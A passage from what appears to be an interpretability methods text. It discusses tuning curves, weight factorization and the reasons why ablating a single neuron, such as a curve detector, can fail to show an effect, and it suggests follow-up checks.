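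For the high-low frequency detectors, the tuning curves and the factorization of the incoming weights are strong evidence for the first two claims. Researchers studying language models sometimes go almost straight from measuring tuning to intervening, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. Such an intervention doesn't require a complete account of the weights that read the representation.

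Ablating a unit sometimes changes nothing, even though the unit has a clear tuning curve and large outgoing weights. Neighbouring units may be providing a similar signal, which is plausible for a curve detector because the tuning curves in its family overlap. Ablating the whole family would test this. The test images may also contain too few examples of the property the unit is tuned to, in which case the researcher should repeat the ablation on images chosen or altered to contain it. If neither test shows an effect, the later units that receive the signal may rarely be close enough to their thresholds for it to change their output. The researcher can check this by recording their pre-activations with and without the ablation.
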